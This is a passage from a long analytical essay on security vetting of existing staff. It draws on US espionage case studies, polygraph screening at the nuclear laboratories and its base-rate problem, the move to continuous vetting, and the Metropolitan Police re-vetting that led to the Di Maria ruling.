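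Herbig recounts that in 2002 the FBI learned from its interviews with Montes that Marta Rita Velazquez had recruited her. Velazquez had worked as a lawyer for a series of federal agencies, including the State Department, since 1989. She resigned in June 2002 and moved to Sweden, out of reach of extradition.

### What the known cases can show

Individual cases may not be typical, so the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept a database of American spies since the 1980s. Herbig took the 209 people in her study from this database, which draws on press reports, court papers and books. Most were convicted, but the study also includes people who defected, died or received immunity, if there was clear evidence against them.

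About two thirds of them (138 of 209) held a security clearance when they began spying. Another 62 held none, and the status of the other nine is unknown. Those who held a clearance are not quite the same group as those who turned after they were hired. Cuba recruited Montes and the State Department analyst Kendall Myers before they were hired, yet neither is on Herbig's list of people without a clearance. Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 got their secrets through an accomplice who had access, so no check on employees would have covered them directly.

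Of the 207 people whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 of them by a foreign intelligence service and the rest by friends or relatives. Some of those 87 already had their jobs when they were recruited, so people recruited before they were hired were probably well under two fifths of the known cases.

In an earlier study, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) examined 150 cases from the same database. They found that very few people had applied for access intending to spy, and argued that agencies should therefore put more of their effort into reassessing experienced staff. But they also found that at least six Americans had gone through screening and kept their clearances while they were spying, and noted that vetting was never designed to detect espionage in progress.

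One reason is that spies do not stand out much on paper. About 80% of the people in the 2002 study had at least one of the concerns listed in the adjudicative guidelines. But spies are so rare, and loyal employees with debts or relatives abroad so common, that these concerns cannot predict espionage by themselves.

The length of spying matters for how often to check. Herbig's counts, grouped by when each person began, are as follows.

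| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |

Of the 155 people who passed information, 56 did so for at least five years, long enough for a five-year reinvestigation to fall due. The other 99 could have started and stopped between two checks. PERSEREC's follow-on study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), found even shorter careers among 83 people who were arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 for taking Defense Department material, whether or not they passed it to anyone. Most had been active for less than two years, and nearly all for less than ten.

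The share of long careers fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. Herbig calls this heartening, but it may be less so than it looks because the table omits anyone who began in 2008 and was still spying undetected in 2015, whereas the authorities have had decades to find those who began in the 1960s. Velazquez, who began in 1983, became publicly known only in 2013. The recent group will probably gain some long careers as more cases come to light.

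Every figure in these studies counts only spies who were caught and whose cases became public. Herbig and Wiskoff note that this leaves out classified cases, spies whom the government identified but chose not to prosecute, and spies nobody has found. The apparent surge of spying in the 1980s arose partly because the government became more willing to prosecute. The authorities did not know that Hanssen had spied between 1979 and 1981 until he told them after his arrest. If he had stopped for good in 1981, he would probably have retired with a clean record and appeared in none of these counts.

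The studies are good evidence that many spies turned after they were hired, but much weaker evidence that few were recruited beforehand, since trained agents are presumably the hardest to catch.

How investigators caught these people is even less certain, because agencies protect their methods and may release misleading accounts. Surveillance and tips made up about three fifths of the methods Herbig could identify. She does not name routine reinvestigation as a category, but she does mention suspicious polygraph results, and a routine polygraph started the inquiry into the CIA officer Jim Nicholson in 1995.

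Colleagues, friends and relatives often knew something before the authorities did. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither a handler nor an accomplice. Financial problems were among the less common warning signs, even though money was the most common motive. This partly weakens the lesson that the CIA and the Webster Commission drew from Ames and Hanssen, though public sources may contain little about people's bank accounts. Herbig and Wiskoff found that reports from co-workers had led to some arrests, but that other spies had continued because the people around them were reluctant to speak up.

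## 1998 to 2011: new checks for scientists already at work

When the FBI introduced polygraph tests for applicants in 1994, it exempted the agents it already employed. Five years later the Department of Energy, which manages the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began testing people who already worked there. Many of the scientists objected, and partly for that reason Congress asked for an independent review of whether such tests can find spies.

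### Polygraph tests at the weapons laboratories

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions. If the person reacts more strongly to the questions that matter than to control questions, the examiner treats this as a sign of lying.

Until 1999 the Energy Department had used the polygraph only to investigate specific events, such as a crime, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In February 1998 President Clinton told the department to rebuild its counterintelligence programme and to consider polygraph screening. Intelligence reports that year suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories, and suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos. The department began polygraph screening in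 March 1999, starting with about 800 people in high-risk programmes.

The department already ran background checks and reinvestigations and monitored some financial records, so the tests were a new check on people it had already vetted. It hoped they would deter leaks and reveal them sooner. It also wanted a quick way to grant interim clearances and settle open questions about individual employees. Examiners could ask about spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unauthorised foreign contacts. A 1988 law barred most private employers from using such tests, but it exempted government tests of atomic-defence contractors.

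The number of people covered changed repeatedly over the next seven years.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department starts testing | about 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes to add contractors with the most sensitive access | 3,000 |
| October 1999 | Congress makes the programme compulsory | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | The Energy Secretary argues that a smaller group is enough | 800 |
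| 2000 | Congress adds staff with access to the most restricted intelligence | about 20,000 |
| 2003 | The deputy secretary recommends a cut | about 4,500 |
| 2006 | The department issues a narrower final rule | 2,000 to 2,500 |

The programme's potential coverage therefore grew 25-fold in less than two years. Politics seems to explain this growth better than any new estimate of the number of spies, since Energy Secretary Bill Richardson thought 800 tests would meet the department's needs and Congress overruled him.

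The Lee case added to the pressure and prompted the testing of thousands of his colleagues. According to Nextgov's *Lee indictment ignites polygraph, security debate* (1999), the department issued its rules on 13 December 1999, three days after the Justice Department indicted Lee on 59 counts of mishandling secrets, and the indictment revived the argument over whether polygraphs work. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information.

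### What the scientists objected to

The scientists' main complaint was that the polygraph test had too little science behind it. In 2000 a panel of experts convened by the House intelligence committee visited the laboratories and found "very negative" attitudes, with objections ranging from cautious and rational to emotional. The panel thought scientists were a special problem because they are used to precise and reliable techniques, and it conceded that the polygraph isn't one. It still called the test an essential part of a counterintelligence programme.

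Congress also required polygraph tests for more than 3,000 new guards and drivers before they could start work, although they had already passed full background investigations and drug tests. This delayed the testing of scientists because the department could run only a limited number of tests, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded*. Similarly, in 1947 the FBI investigated applicants to the atomic programme before it investigated the people who had built the bomb.

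A commission on science and security at the laboratories, chaired by John Hamre, reported in 2002 that polygraph screening had caused "severe morale problems". It recommended screening only people with access to the most sensitive information. It also warned that simplistic use of the test would eventually undermine security, presumably because security depends on staff who cooperate and report problems.

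The evidence on recruitment and departures is much weaker. Experts warned that good scientists might leave or refuse to come, which is plausible, but no one seems to have published a count of how many did. The Congressional Research Service's history doesn't include one. Some staff protested loudly, and the department then cut its plan from 3,000 tests to 800, but that doesn't show that the laboratories lost many people.

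### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, published the review Congress had requested as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council examined 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all of which tested lies about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It concluded that such tests can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, at least when the people tested have no training in how to beat them.

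Screening staff is harder because there is no specific incident to ask about. An employee who once complained about work to a spouse may not know how to answer when asked whether they have ever revealed classified information. The council therefore thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate in screening than in the studies. It also worried that spies could learn to control their reactions, and that truthful people might react like liars if they belonged to stigmatised groups or others believed they were guilty.

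The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. That accuracy was higher than the evidence justified. The examiner has to decide how strong a reaction counts as failing, and the council calculated the results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Spies flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Spies missed | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
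|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to flag few loyal people | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If b is the base rate, s is the share of spies whom the test flags and f is the share of loyal people whom it flags, then:

chance that a flagged person is a spy = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

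At the first threshold, b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16. The top of the fraction is 0.0008 and the bottom is about 0.1606, which gives 0.005, or one in 200. An employer using this threshold would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and would miss two more. At the stricter threshold it would investigate only 41 people, but most of the spies would keep their access.

The polygraph performs poorly in personnel screening mainly because so few of the people tested are guilty. Suppose investigators gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the first threshold, 83% of those who failed would be guilty, and at the second, 98%. A detective could therefore reasonably find the polygraph useful while a personnel office found it nearly worthless, even with the same machine and examiner.

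The odds are the same in small organisations. In a company of 1,000 people with one spy, the first threshold would flag about 160 loyal employees and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy.

Even if the employer gave a second, equally accurate test to everyone who failed at the first threshold, and the two tests' errors were independent, about six spies and 256 loyal people would fail again. Only about 2.4% of those who failed twice would be spies. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who is nervous during one polygraph is likely to be nervous during the next. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council pointed out that nobody has such a follow-up for the polygraph. It recommended that agencies, if they test at all, treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation.

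An employer also learns very little when someone passes the test. Before any test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass at the stricter threshold, 8 in 9,959 are spies, or about one in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found in its discussions with officials that many believed passing "cleared" a person. The Defense Department had reported that only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, gave significant responses or useful information in its counterintelligence tests. The council took such a low rate as a sign that most major threats would pass, and thought someone like Hanssen might easily have passed several times.

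### Which other checks have the same problem

The National Research Council stressed that its conclusions apply to any check of similar accuracy, and that nobody had shown any alternative to be more accurate. The alternatives included reading facial expressions, voices and brain activity, as well as background investigations and questionnaires. The arithmetic also applies to searching everyone's finances for signs of trouble and to software that flags unusual use of data.

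A check can avoid the problem if it looks for something that almost no loyal employee has. Suppose a check for forged qualifications and false identities catches half of the ten spies and wrongly flags only one loyal person in 10,000. About five of every six people it flags would be spies. It would still miss the other five spies, including any trained agent who applied under a real name with a real degree.

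Testing fewer people produces fewer false alarms and so reduces the cost of investigating them. The Webster Commission had claimed that it would also minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council objected that this is not strictly true, because each loyal person who takes the test is as likely to fail as before. A flagged person is more likely to be a spy only if the smaller group contains a larger share of spies. The share may well be larger in the posts where a foreign intelligence service most wants spies, but nobody can measure it.

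A false alarm also does more harm when it involves a serving scientist rather than an applicant, because the laboratory has already trained the scientist, whose skills and knowledge are hard to replace. This is an argument for treating grandfathered staff more gently than newcomers, even though they may be just as dangerous. But a missed spy also does more harm with more access, and long-serving staff often have the most. An employer therefore has stronger reasons both to test these people and to avoid acting on a mistaken result.

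The strongest argument for the polygraph, which the Webster Commission had made, is that it deters people and gets them to talk. It can do both if people merely believe it works. The National Research Council thought this likely, though it was struck by how little research there was on deterrence. Supporters were also more confident than the Council about accuracy. The American Polygraph Association cited 80 research projects with accuracy between 80% and 98%, but most of these concerned specific events. Even a test that caught 98% of the ten spies and wrongly flagged only 2% of the loyal staff would fail about 200 loyal people.

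### How the department narrowed its tests

The department was slow to change its policy. In April 2003 Spencer Abraham, by then the Energy Secretary, proposed to keep screening, arguing that the department used a failed test only to start an investigation. Senator Jeff Bingaman replied that an inaccurate test could create false confidence. Senator Pete Domenici, chair of the Senate energy committee, called the system an affront.

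That September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told Congress that he had recommended limiting compulsory tests to people with regular access to the most sensitive information. He also wanted random tests, since staff can prepare for tests given at fixed intervals.

The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), requires a counterintelligence evaluation for applicants to certain high-risk posts and another every five years for people already in them. Under this rule an evaluation no longer includes a polygraph for everyone. The Congressional Research Service lists five reasons for a test:

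- an evaluation suggests hidden dealings with a foreign power, organisation or person
- the employee will do work involving another agency that requires a test
- an agency to which the employee is moving asks for one
- the employee comes up in a random selection
- the department is investigating a specific incident

Examiners must record every test on video and audio, and the department cannot refuse someone access on the result alone.

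This was a sensible response to the base-rate problem. People against whom there is already some evidence should include a higher share of real threats, so a failed test is more informative. Random tests preserve some deterrence at a lower cost. But a careful spy who gives no cause for suspicion and avoids random selection would never be tested, so the department had accepted that it would have to find such a spy by other means.

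### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory case

At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, staff in non-sensitive posts objected to a background check that was much more ordinary than the intrusive test for weapons laboratory staff with dangerous secrets. In *National Aeronautics and Space Administration et al. v. Nelson et al* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the government could apply the check to people who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for decades without one.

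NASA owns the laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs its staff. Eisenhower's 1953 order had made background checks standard for civil servants, but no general rule covered contractors' employees. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered uniform identification standards for both groups, following a recommendation of the commission on the 11 September attacks. Contract staff who needed long-term access to federal buildings had until October 2007 to complete a check. The laboratory's managers told staff that anyone who missed the deadline would lose access and face dismissal.

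The check began with a questionnaire about the employee's past addresses, education, jobs and references. It also asked about illegal drugs in the past year and, if the employee had used any, about treatment or counselling. The government ran the answers through FBI and other federal databases. It sent a two-page form to references and landlords, asking whether they had any reason to doubt the person's honesty or knew anything adverse about their finances, mental stability, behaviour or "other matters".

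About two months before the deadline, 28 employees sued. They included a leading troubleshooter on the Kepler space observatory and an engineer who had helped plan the trajectories of the Apollo Moon landings. The employees argued that the Constitution protects a right to keep personal information private, and that the question about drug treatment and the open-ended form violated it. They did not object to most of the questionnaire.

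They also feared what the government would do with the answers. A document that appeared for a time on the laboratory's internal network listed factors that could make someone unsuitable, including health problems and "carnal knowledge". It listed homosexuality and adultery as possible security issues if they exposed a person to blackmail. The dismissals of the 1950s gave staff reason to take this seriously. NASA's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the agency did not use the document. A lower court had already held that it was too early to challenge the criteria.

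A federal district court refused to stop the checks, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, granted an injunction in 2007. It later ruled that the treatment question served no legitimate interest and that the form for references was too broad, so both were probably unconstitutional.

In January 2011 the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, with one justice taking no part. Samuel Alito wrote for six of the eight. He assumed, without deciding, that a constitutional right to informational privacy exists, and held that these questions would not violate it. The government has more freedom when it manages its own staff than when it regulates citizens, and millions of private employers use similar checks. It therefore had to show only that its questions were reasonable, not that they were necessary or the least intrusive available. The treatment question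 was reasonable because NASA counted treatment in a drug user's favour. The Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies can do with personal records, gave the answers enough protection from public disclosure.

The employees had also argued in their brief that many of them had worked at the laboratory for years and that the institute had checked their references when it hired them. In a footnote, Alito doubted that the institute had checked them all, and wrote that even if it had, an employer's earlier check did not reduce the government's interest in making its own. Although the employees' lawyer had dropped the argument by then, the footnote is the most direct statement in the case that a good record and an earlier check did not exempt grandfathered staff.

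The ruling covered only reasonable questions in a basic check with legal limits on disclosure. It did not settle whether an agency could ask more intrusive questions or what it could do with the answers. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have ruled that there is no constitutional right to informational privacy. Scalia complained that the majority had left the law uncertain, and thought legislatures should decide how to protect privacy. The Court also did not consider whether the check would catch a spy, and one with no criminal record and friendly references would probably have passed.

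### Bruce Ivins and his medical records

Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which had hired him in 1980. In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins, acting alone, had prepared and mailed them. He died of an apparently deliberate overdose in 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him.

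The case against him never went to trial. The Justice Department closed it in February 2010, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The council's committee reviewed the laboratory science, which investigators had used to narrow their search for the source of the anthrax, but not the psychological evidence. Its chair, Alice Gast, said that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

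In July 2009 the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a separate panel to study Ivins's mental health and suggest how to prevent future attacks. Its nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross, for which Ivins had volunteered. They had access to sealed medical records that went back to 1978, two years before the Army hired him, according to CBS News.

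The panel concluded in 2011 that Ivins's history should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. The evidence was in his medical record, and officials could have obtained it "had it been pursued", according to findings quoted by Good Morning America. The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up on his troubling behaviour.

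The panel also found the FBI's case against him persuasive, but this is weak further evidence of his guilt because the members worked from the FBI's own files and their chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had advised the bureau during the investigation. They also knew how the case had ended, which makes old warning signs look clearer than they were. Their criticism of the Army's vetting is stronger because it doesn't depend on his guilt. If his records were as alarming as the panel thought, somebody should have read them before giving him access to anthrax.

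Ivins kept his laboratory access for at least six years after the attacks. In July 2000 he had written in an email that his psychiatrist and counsellor thought he might have a paranoid personality disorder, and between 2000 and 2006 he received prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-anxiety drugs. Fort Detrick revoked his access in November 2007, after the FBI had raided his home, according to The New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab*. The ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect* says he was cleared for the most dangerous laboratories until 10 July 2008, so he may have lost access and regained it.

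The base-rate problem is also a reason not to remove everyone with a psychiatric history from laboratories. The New York Sun put the number of American scientists working with deadly toxins at about 14,000. If one in twenty of them had taken similar medicines, a rule against such people would remove 700 scientists, nearly all of them harmless, and give the rest a good reason to avoid seeing a doctor. A narrower check that compares what employees declare with their records might have drawn attention to Ivins, though many harmless people also leave a psychiatrist off a form.

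## 2013 to 2026: continuous vetting and mass re-checks

In 2013, two contractor employees showed what could go wrong between background checks. In June, Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large number of classified documents. In September, Aaron Alexis, who held a Secret clearance, shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him after he received the clearance, once over a gunshot, but a Secret clearance normally required reinvestigation only every ten years.

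These cases called for different remedies. An automated search of arrest records could have alerted a security officer to Alexis years before the shooting. Police or bank records would probably not have exposed Snowden, and his case was a better argument for limiting and logging what people can copy. The reform that followed dealt mainly with problems that show up in official records, as Alexis's did.

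The government launched that reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. According to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade*, the government wanted a single vetting system with faster clearances, easier moves between agencies and continuous vetting, because it no longer thought checks five or ten years apart were adequate. The *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees the reform, records that the officials in charge adopted four goals for it in June 2025 and listed getting people to work faster first.

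### From enrolment to decision

The government's personnel office, OPM, set out the conditions for enrolling serving staff in continuous vetting in *Continuous Vetting Enrollment and Purged Records*. An agency can enrol someone only if an earlier investigation, at the level the post requires, ended in a favourable decision. If the agency has no record of that investigation, it must start a new one and enrol the person after deciding the case.

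An employee whose old file survives goes straight into the automated system, while one whose file was purged gets a fresh investigation and so ends up better vetted, for reasons unrelated to risk. Investigating everyone afresh would have avoided this disparity but required millions of new investigations.

The system combines automated record searches with information from the person's own agency and investigations triggered by a date or an event, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

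One source of arrest records is Rap Back, an FBI service that keeps a person's fingerprints on file and notifies the employer if police later arrest them. In February 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) announced that it was extending Rap Back from a pilot group to contractors' staff more widely, according to a news item on its *Industry DISS Automated Provisioning Initiative* page. Many of those people had already been in continuous vetting for years, so enrollment has evidently not meant the same checks for everyone.

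DCSA's staff must validate each alert before anyone acts on it, since an arrest record may belong to someone else with the same name. After the investigation and adjudication, the agency may work with the employee to reduce the problem, or it may suspend or revoke the clearance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's personnel vetting, clearance process still plagued by problems*.

The main benefit of continuous vetting is earlier detection. If an arrest is equally likely at any point between reinvestigations, the next one will come two and a half years later on average in a five-year cycle, and five years later in a ten-year cycle. Continuous vetting cuts this delay to the time it takes for the record to reach a database and for staff to deal with the alert.

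### Replacing the reinvestigations

The Defense Department also used enrolment to reduce a backlog. It began to screen the questionnaires of people due for reinvestigation, enrol the lower-risk people in automated checks and order a full reinvestigation only for the rest. By 2021 it had enrolled all its clearance holders, 3.6 million people according to FEDmanager's *Federal Employee Vetting Doctrine Advances Security Clearance Reform*.

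The deferral of periodic reinvestigations became permanent. The Performance Accountability Council now describes the practice as largely a thing of the past. In spring 2026 it ended reinvestigations for "non-sensitive public trust" posts, whose holders could damage confidence in the government but not national security, and it was working with agencies to get rid of those they had already ordered. A small number continue for national security staff, mainly to look into serious alerts.

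Continuous vetting puts grandfathered staff under monitoring that didn't exist when they were hired, but nobody reviews the years before it started. They also lose the interviews. Those were often superficial, as the FBI's were in the 1990s, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. Still, a supervisor mentioned Robert Hanssen's trouble with an assistant director in an interview, and no bank or court would have had a record of that.

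The reform still requires another check when an employee moves up to a more sensitive post. The council cited requests for these upgrades as one reason for a growing caseload in 2026. A move to a post at the same level or a lower one counts as a "transfer of trust", and the new employer is supposed to do as little extra vetting as possible. Inside the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, authorising such a transfer took up to two days in spring 2026. This is a sensible way to save investigators' time, but it also means that an employee with a weak original check can move between posts at the same level for an entire career without anyone doing a better one.

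### Four million people and a late computer system

By January 2025 the government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in continuous vetting, according to the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), an official account of the reform under the Biden administration. *Federal Workforce*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives the same result but attributes it to the Performance Accountability Council, so it is not an independent count.

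DCSA (2025) put the number of people in continuous vetting at about 4.18 million in fiscal year 2025. In September 2026, a DCSA official said that about 948,000 of those enrolled, roughly a quarter, worked in industry, according to ExecutiveGov.

These people are not yet in the full version of the system. The council distinguishes three levels of continuous vetting, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. National security staff are at level 1.5, and the council expects to move them to 2.0 in fiscal year 2028 if the necessary software is ready. In January 2025, the target for enrolling all public trust staff was fiscal year 2025, but by mid-2026 the council's target was the end of 2027. The difference may be partly because the later target is harder to meet, since it refers to the more complete levels.

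There is less evidence on what continuous vetting finds. The council publishes a chart of alerts for each quarter, which separates new information from matters that the employee or someone else had already reported. The council says the system continues to turn up useful information nobody had reported. But the chart does not label its bars with figures, and the council does not say how many alerts ended with somebody losing access. Without that number, nobody outside the government can work out how many alerts were false positives.

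The number of alerts waiting for an investigation to resolve them is a better indication of the workload. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), it rose from 9,000 to 27,000, or about one for every 155 people enrolled. DCSA's total of pending investigations had meanwhile grown from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. The council blamed this growth on the alerts and a surge of requests for new and upgraded posts.

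LaToya Coleman, who runs enterprise security at the contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. She asked for expected processing times and wanted DCSA to involve companies' own security officers in resolving alerts. Her complaint resembles that of the CIA officers who waited years in the 1990s for their polygraph cases to be closed, although a query about a debt is less serious than suspected spying.

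The computer system meant to support the reform has been the biggest source of delay. The Defense Department has been developing the system, called National Background Investigation Services, since 2016. It was due to go live in 2019, but by 2025 that date had slipped to 2027, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances. In February 2026 the congressional auditors found that the programme still had no reliable schedule, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program* reported. Of 43 agencies that answered a survey question about adapting their own computer systems to the reform, 42 called the work moderately or very challenging, according to the National Association of Federal Veterinarians' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*.

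Figures differ on whether the reform has made clearances faster. The council reports that the time taken to investigate people for the highest-risk posts, including those with Top Secret access, fell from 157 days to 60. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose consistently between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The findings differ partly because the council's number covers only the investigation, leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and includes more recent months. The council has warned that its results will look worse later in 2026, when it starts counting every case.

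### Jack Teixeira and the spy with clean records

The case of Jack Teixeira is a hard test of these vetting measures. Teixeira was a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who worked on an intelligence unit's computers. He received a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and shared classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with a group on Discord, an online chat service. The FBI arrested him in April 2023.

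The Defense Department had by then enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting, so Teixeira was presumably covered while he was leaking. It didn't stop him, because sharing documents with an online group creates no entry in a court, credit or travel database, and he was not doing it for money. The old five-year reinvestigation would not have stopped him either, since it would not have been due until about 2026. He was not a grandfathered employee, as he had recently passed a check for the highest level of clearance.

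The people around him knew things that were not in the databases. Supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified intelligence and had told him to stop, and they later noticed him looking at material unrelated to his job. They did not pass all of this on to the security officials who could have cut off his access. Continuous vetting is supposed to include information from a person's own agency, so the system had a place for such a report, but nobody made one in time. Jaros and colleagues found the same pattern in many older cases.

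A trained agent would be even harder to detect. Someone who lives on their salary, never gets arrested and declares every foreign holiday will produce no alerts. If a foreign service recruited that person before they were hired, the searches would also start too late to find the recruitment, as they would have for Ana Montes.

Even if spies did set off alerts, they would be difficult to pick out. Suppose one in 100,000 of the 4.18 million people enrolled is a spy, or about 42 people. If all of them were among the 27,000 pending cases, investigators would have to review about 640 cases for each spy. This is a strong argument against treating enrolment as proof of loyalty. It does little to weaken the case for continuous vetting as a whole, since an employer has good reasons to know about an arrest for assault or a ruinous debt whether or not espionage is involved.

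### Re-checking the police after Couzens and Carrick

British police forces had to deal with old allegations against people who were still serving, whereas the American system monitors staff for new problems.

Two officers from the same Metropolitan Police command, which protects Parliament and diplomats, caused the crisis. Wayne Couzens kidnapped, raped and murdered Sarah Everard in 2021. David Carrick later admitted dozens of offences, including rapes, committed over nearly two decades. A 2017 vetting check on Carrick missed an allegation of domestic abuse, according to The Straits Times' *London police failed to vet thousands of recruits*. The article describes this as a hiring check, but Carrick had joined the force in 2001, so it was a re-check of a serving officer.

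After Carrick's conviction in 2023, the government asked police forces to check the names of their officers and staff against the Police National Database, where forces share intelligence and records of allegations. Like the name check in Truman's loyalty programme, this could find only people who already had a file. That limit mattered less in checking the police than in searching for hidden agents, because women had reported Carrick more than once and nobody had put the reports together.

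The Metropolitan Police (the Met) went further. It started Operation Onyx, a review of every allegation of sexual offending or domestic violence made against serving officers between April 2012 and January 2023, and Operation Assure, which reconsidered officers' vetting clearance where the Met had some sign of wrongdoing. Concentrating on these officers was a sensible response to the base-rate problem.

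The vetting test had two stages. The reviewer first asked whether there were reasonable grounds for suspecting that the officer had been involved in crime, had financial vulnerabilities or was the subject of other adverse information. If so, the reviewer then decided whether it was appropriate in all the circumstances to withhold clearance. Managers were supposed to look for a suitable post that required a lower level of clearance, but an officer who could not hold even the lowest level could not use police systems or enter police buildings unsupervised.

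By September 2024, the Metropolitan Police had considered or was considering some 221 officers under Operation Assure. It had referred 37 of them to dismissal proceedings and dismissed eight. The force's *Met wins legal challenge as part of determined drive for higher standards* gives a larger figure of 96 officers "sacked or resigned" over 18 months because of vetting removal. If both counts cover the same people, 88 resigned, or 11 for every one dismissed, a ratio similar to that produced by the loyalty boards of the 1940s.

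Some of those departures seem justified. In one case, intelligence checks found that police in the United States had arrested a serving officer who had travelled to meet a 13-year-old girl. He resigned when the Met told him it would review his vetting. But the Met chose its own examples, and we can learn little from them about the officers whose files were less clear.

### The Di Maria ruling

Lino Di Maria joined the Met in 2004, passed a vetting renewal about ten years later and passed a deeper check in 2017, when he applied for a more sensitive role. By 2023 he was a sergeant running a team in forensic services. By then, two women had accused him of rape, one of them twice, and colleagues had complained about his behaviour towards women. He denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors took no action on the first woman's allegations, the second woman chose not to pursue hers, and misconduct investigators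 found no case to answer over either woman's allegations.

In June 2022 a professional standards panel reviewed Di Maria's whole history, took no action and warned him that another such allegation could have serious consequences. The detective superintendent who chaired the panel wrote in March 2023 that the case did not warrant referral to Operation Assure, but others referred it anyway. In September 2023 the Met withdrew his clearance, partly because of his behaviour in the vetting interview, where he was visibly upset. The commander who rejected his appeal reasoned that so many allegations were unlikely to be "entirely devoid of truth".

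The Met then put him on paid leave and referred him to a panel for "gross incompetence", on the grounds that he could not do his job without clearance. The panel could not reopen the vetting decision, so dismissal was inevitable, and it would have put him on a list that keeps people out of every police force for years. The vetting interview had in effect decided the outcome, and he had no lawyer there and no chance to question the women or call witnesses.

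Di Maria took the Met to the High Court, and in February 2025 the judge quashed the force's decision (Lang, 2025, *R (Di Maria) v Met Police and Ors*). She held that the Met had no legal power to dismiss an officer for losing clearance, and that it could not use informal vetting procedures to avoid the safeguards of a misconduct case. The problem was specific to officers, whom ordinary employment law does not cover. Forces could use that law to dismiss civilian staff who lost clearance.

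Lang also found a breach of the right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights. Where an officer stands to lose the minimum clearance, and so the job, she required:

- detailed written notice of the concerns, with the evidence behind them
- a chance to answer in full and to offer evidence in reply
- a hearing, unless the facts are not in dispute, there is no prospect of the officer losing clearance or the officer does not want one
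- permission to call or cross-examine witnesses where their evidence is likely to settle an important disputed fact
- the right to bring a lawyer

She allowed the police to make the decision internally, since a court could review it afterwards, and to withhold sensitive evidence if disclosing it would harm the public interest. An employer investigating a suspected spy would have more need to withhold evidence than the Met did.

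The case also showed why someone should test the evidence before an officer loses their job over it. When Lang asked about the accuracy of the vetting report during the case, it emerged that its author had wrongly recorded a referral to a disciplinary process and restrictions on Di Maria's duties that the 2022 review had never adopted. These were not the central allegations, but the author had used the supposed restrictions to argue that Di Maria was unsuitable even with limits on his work.

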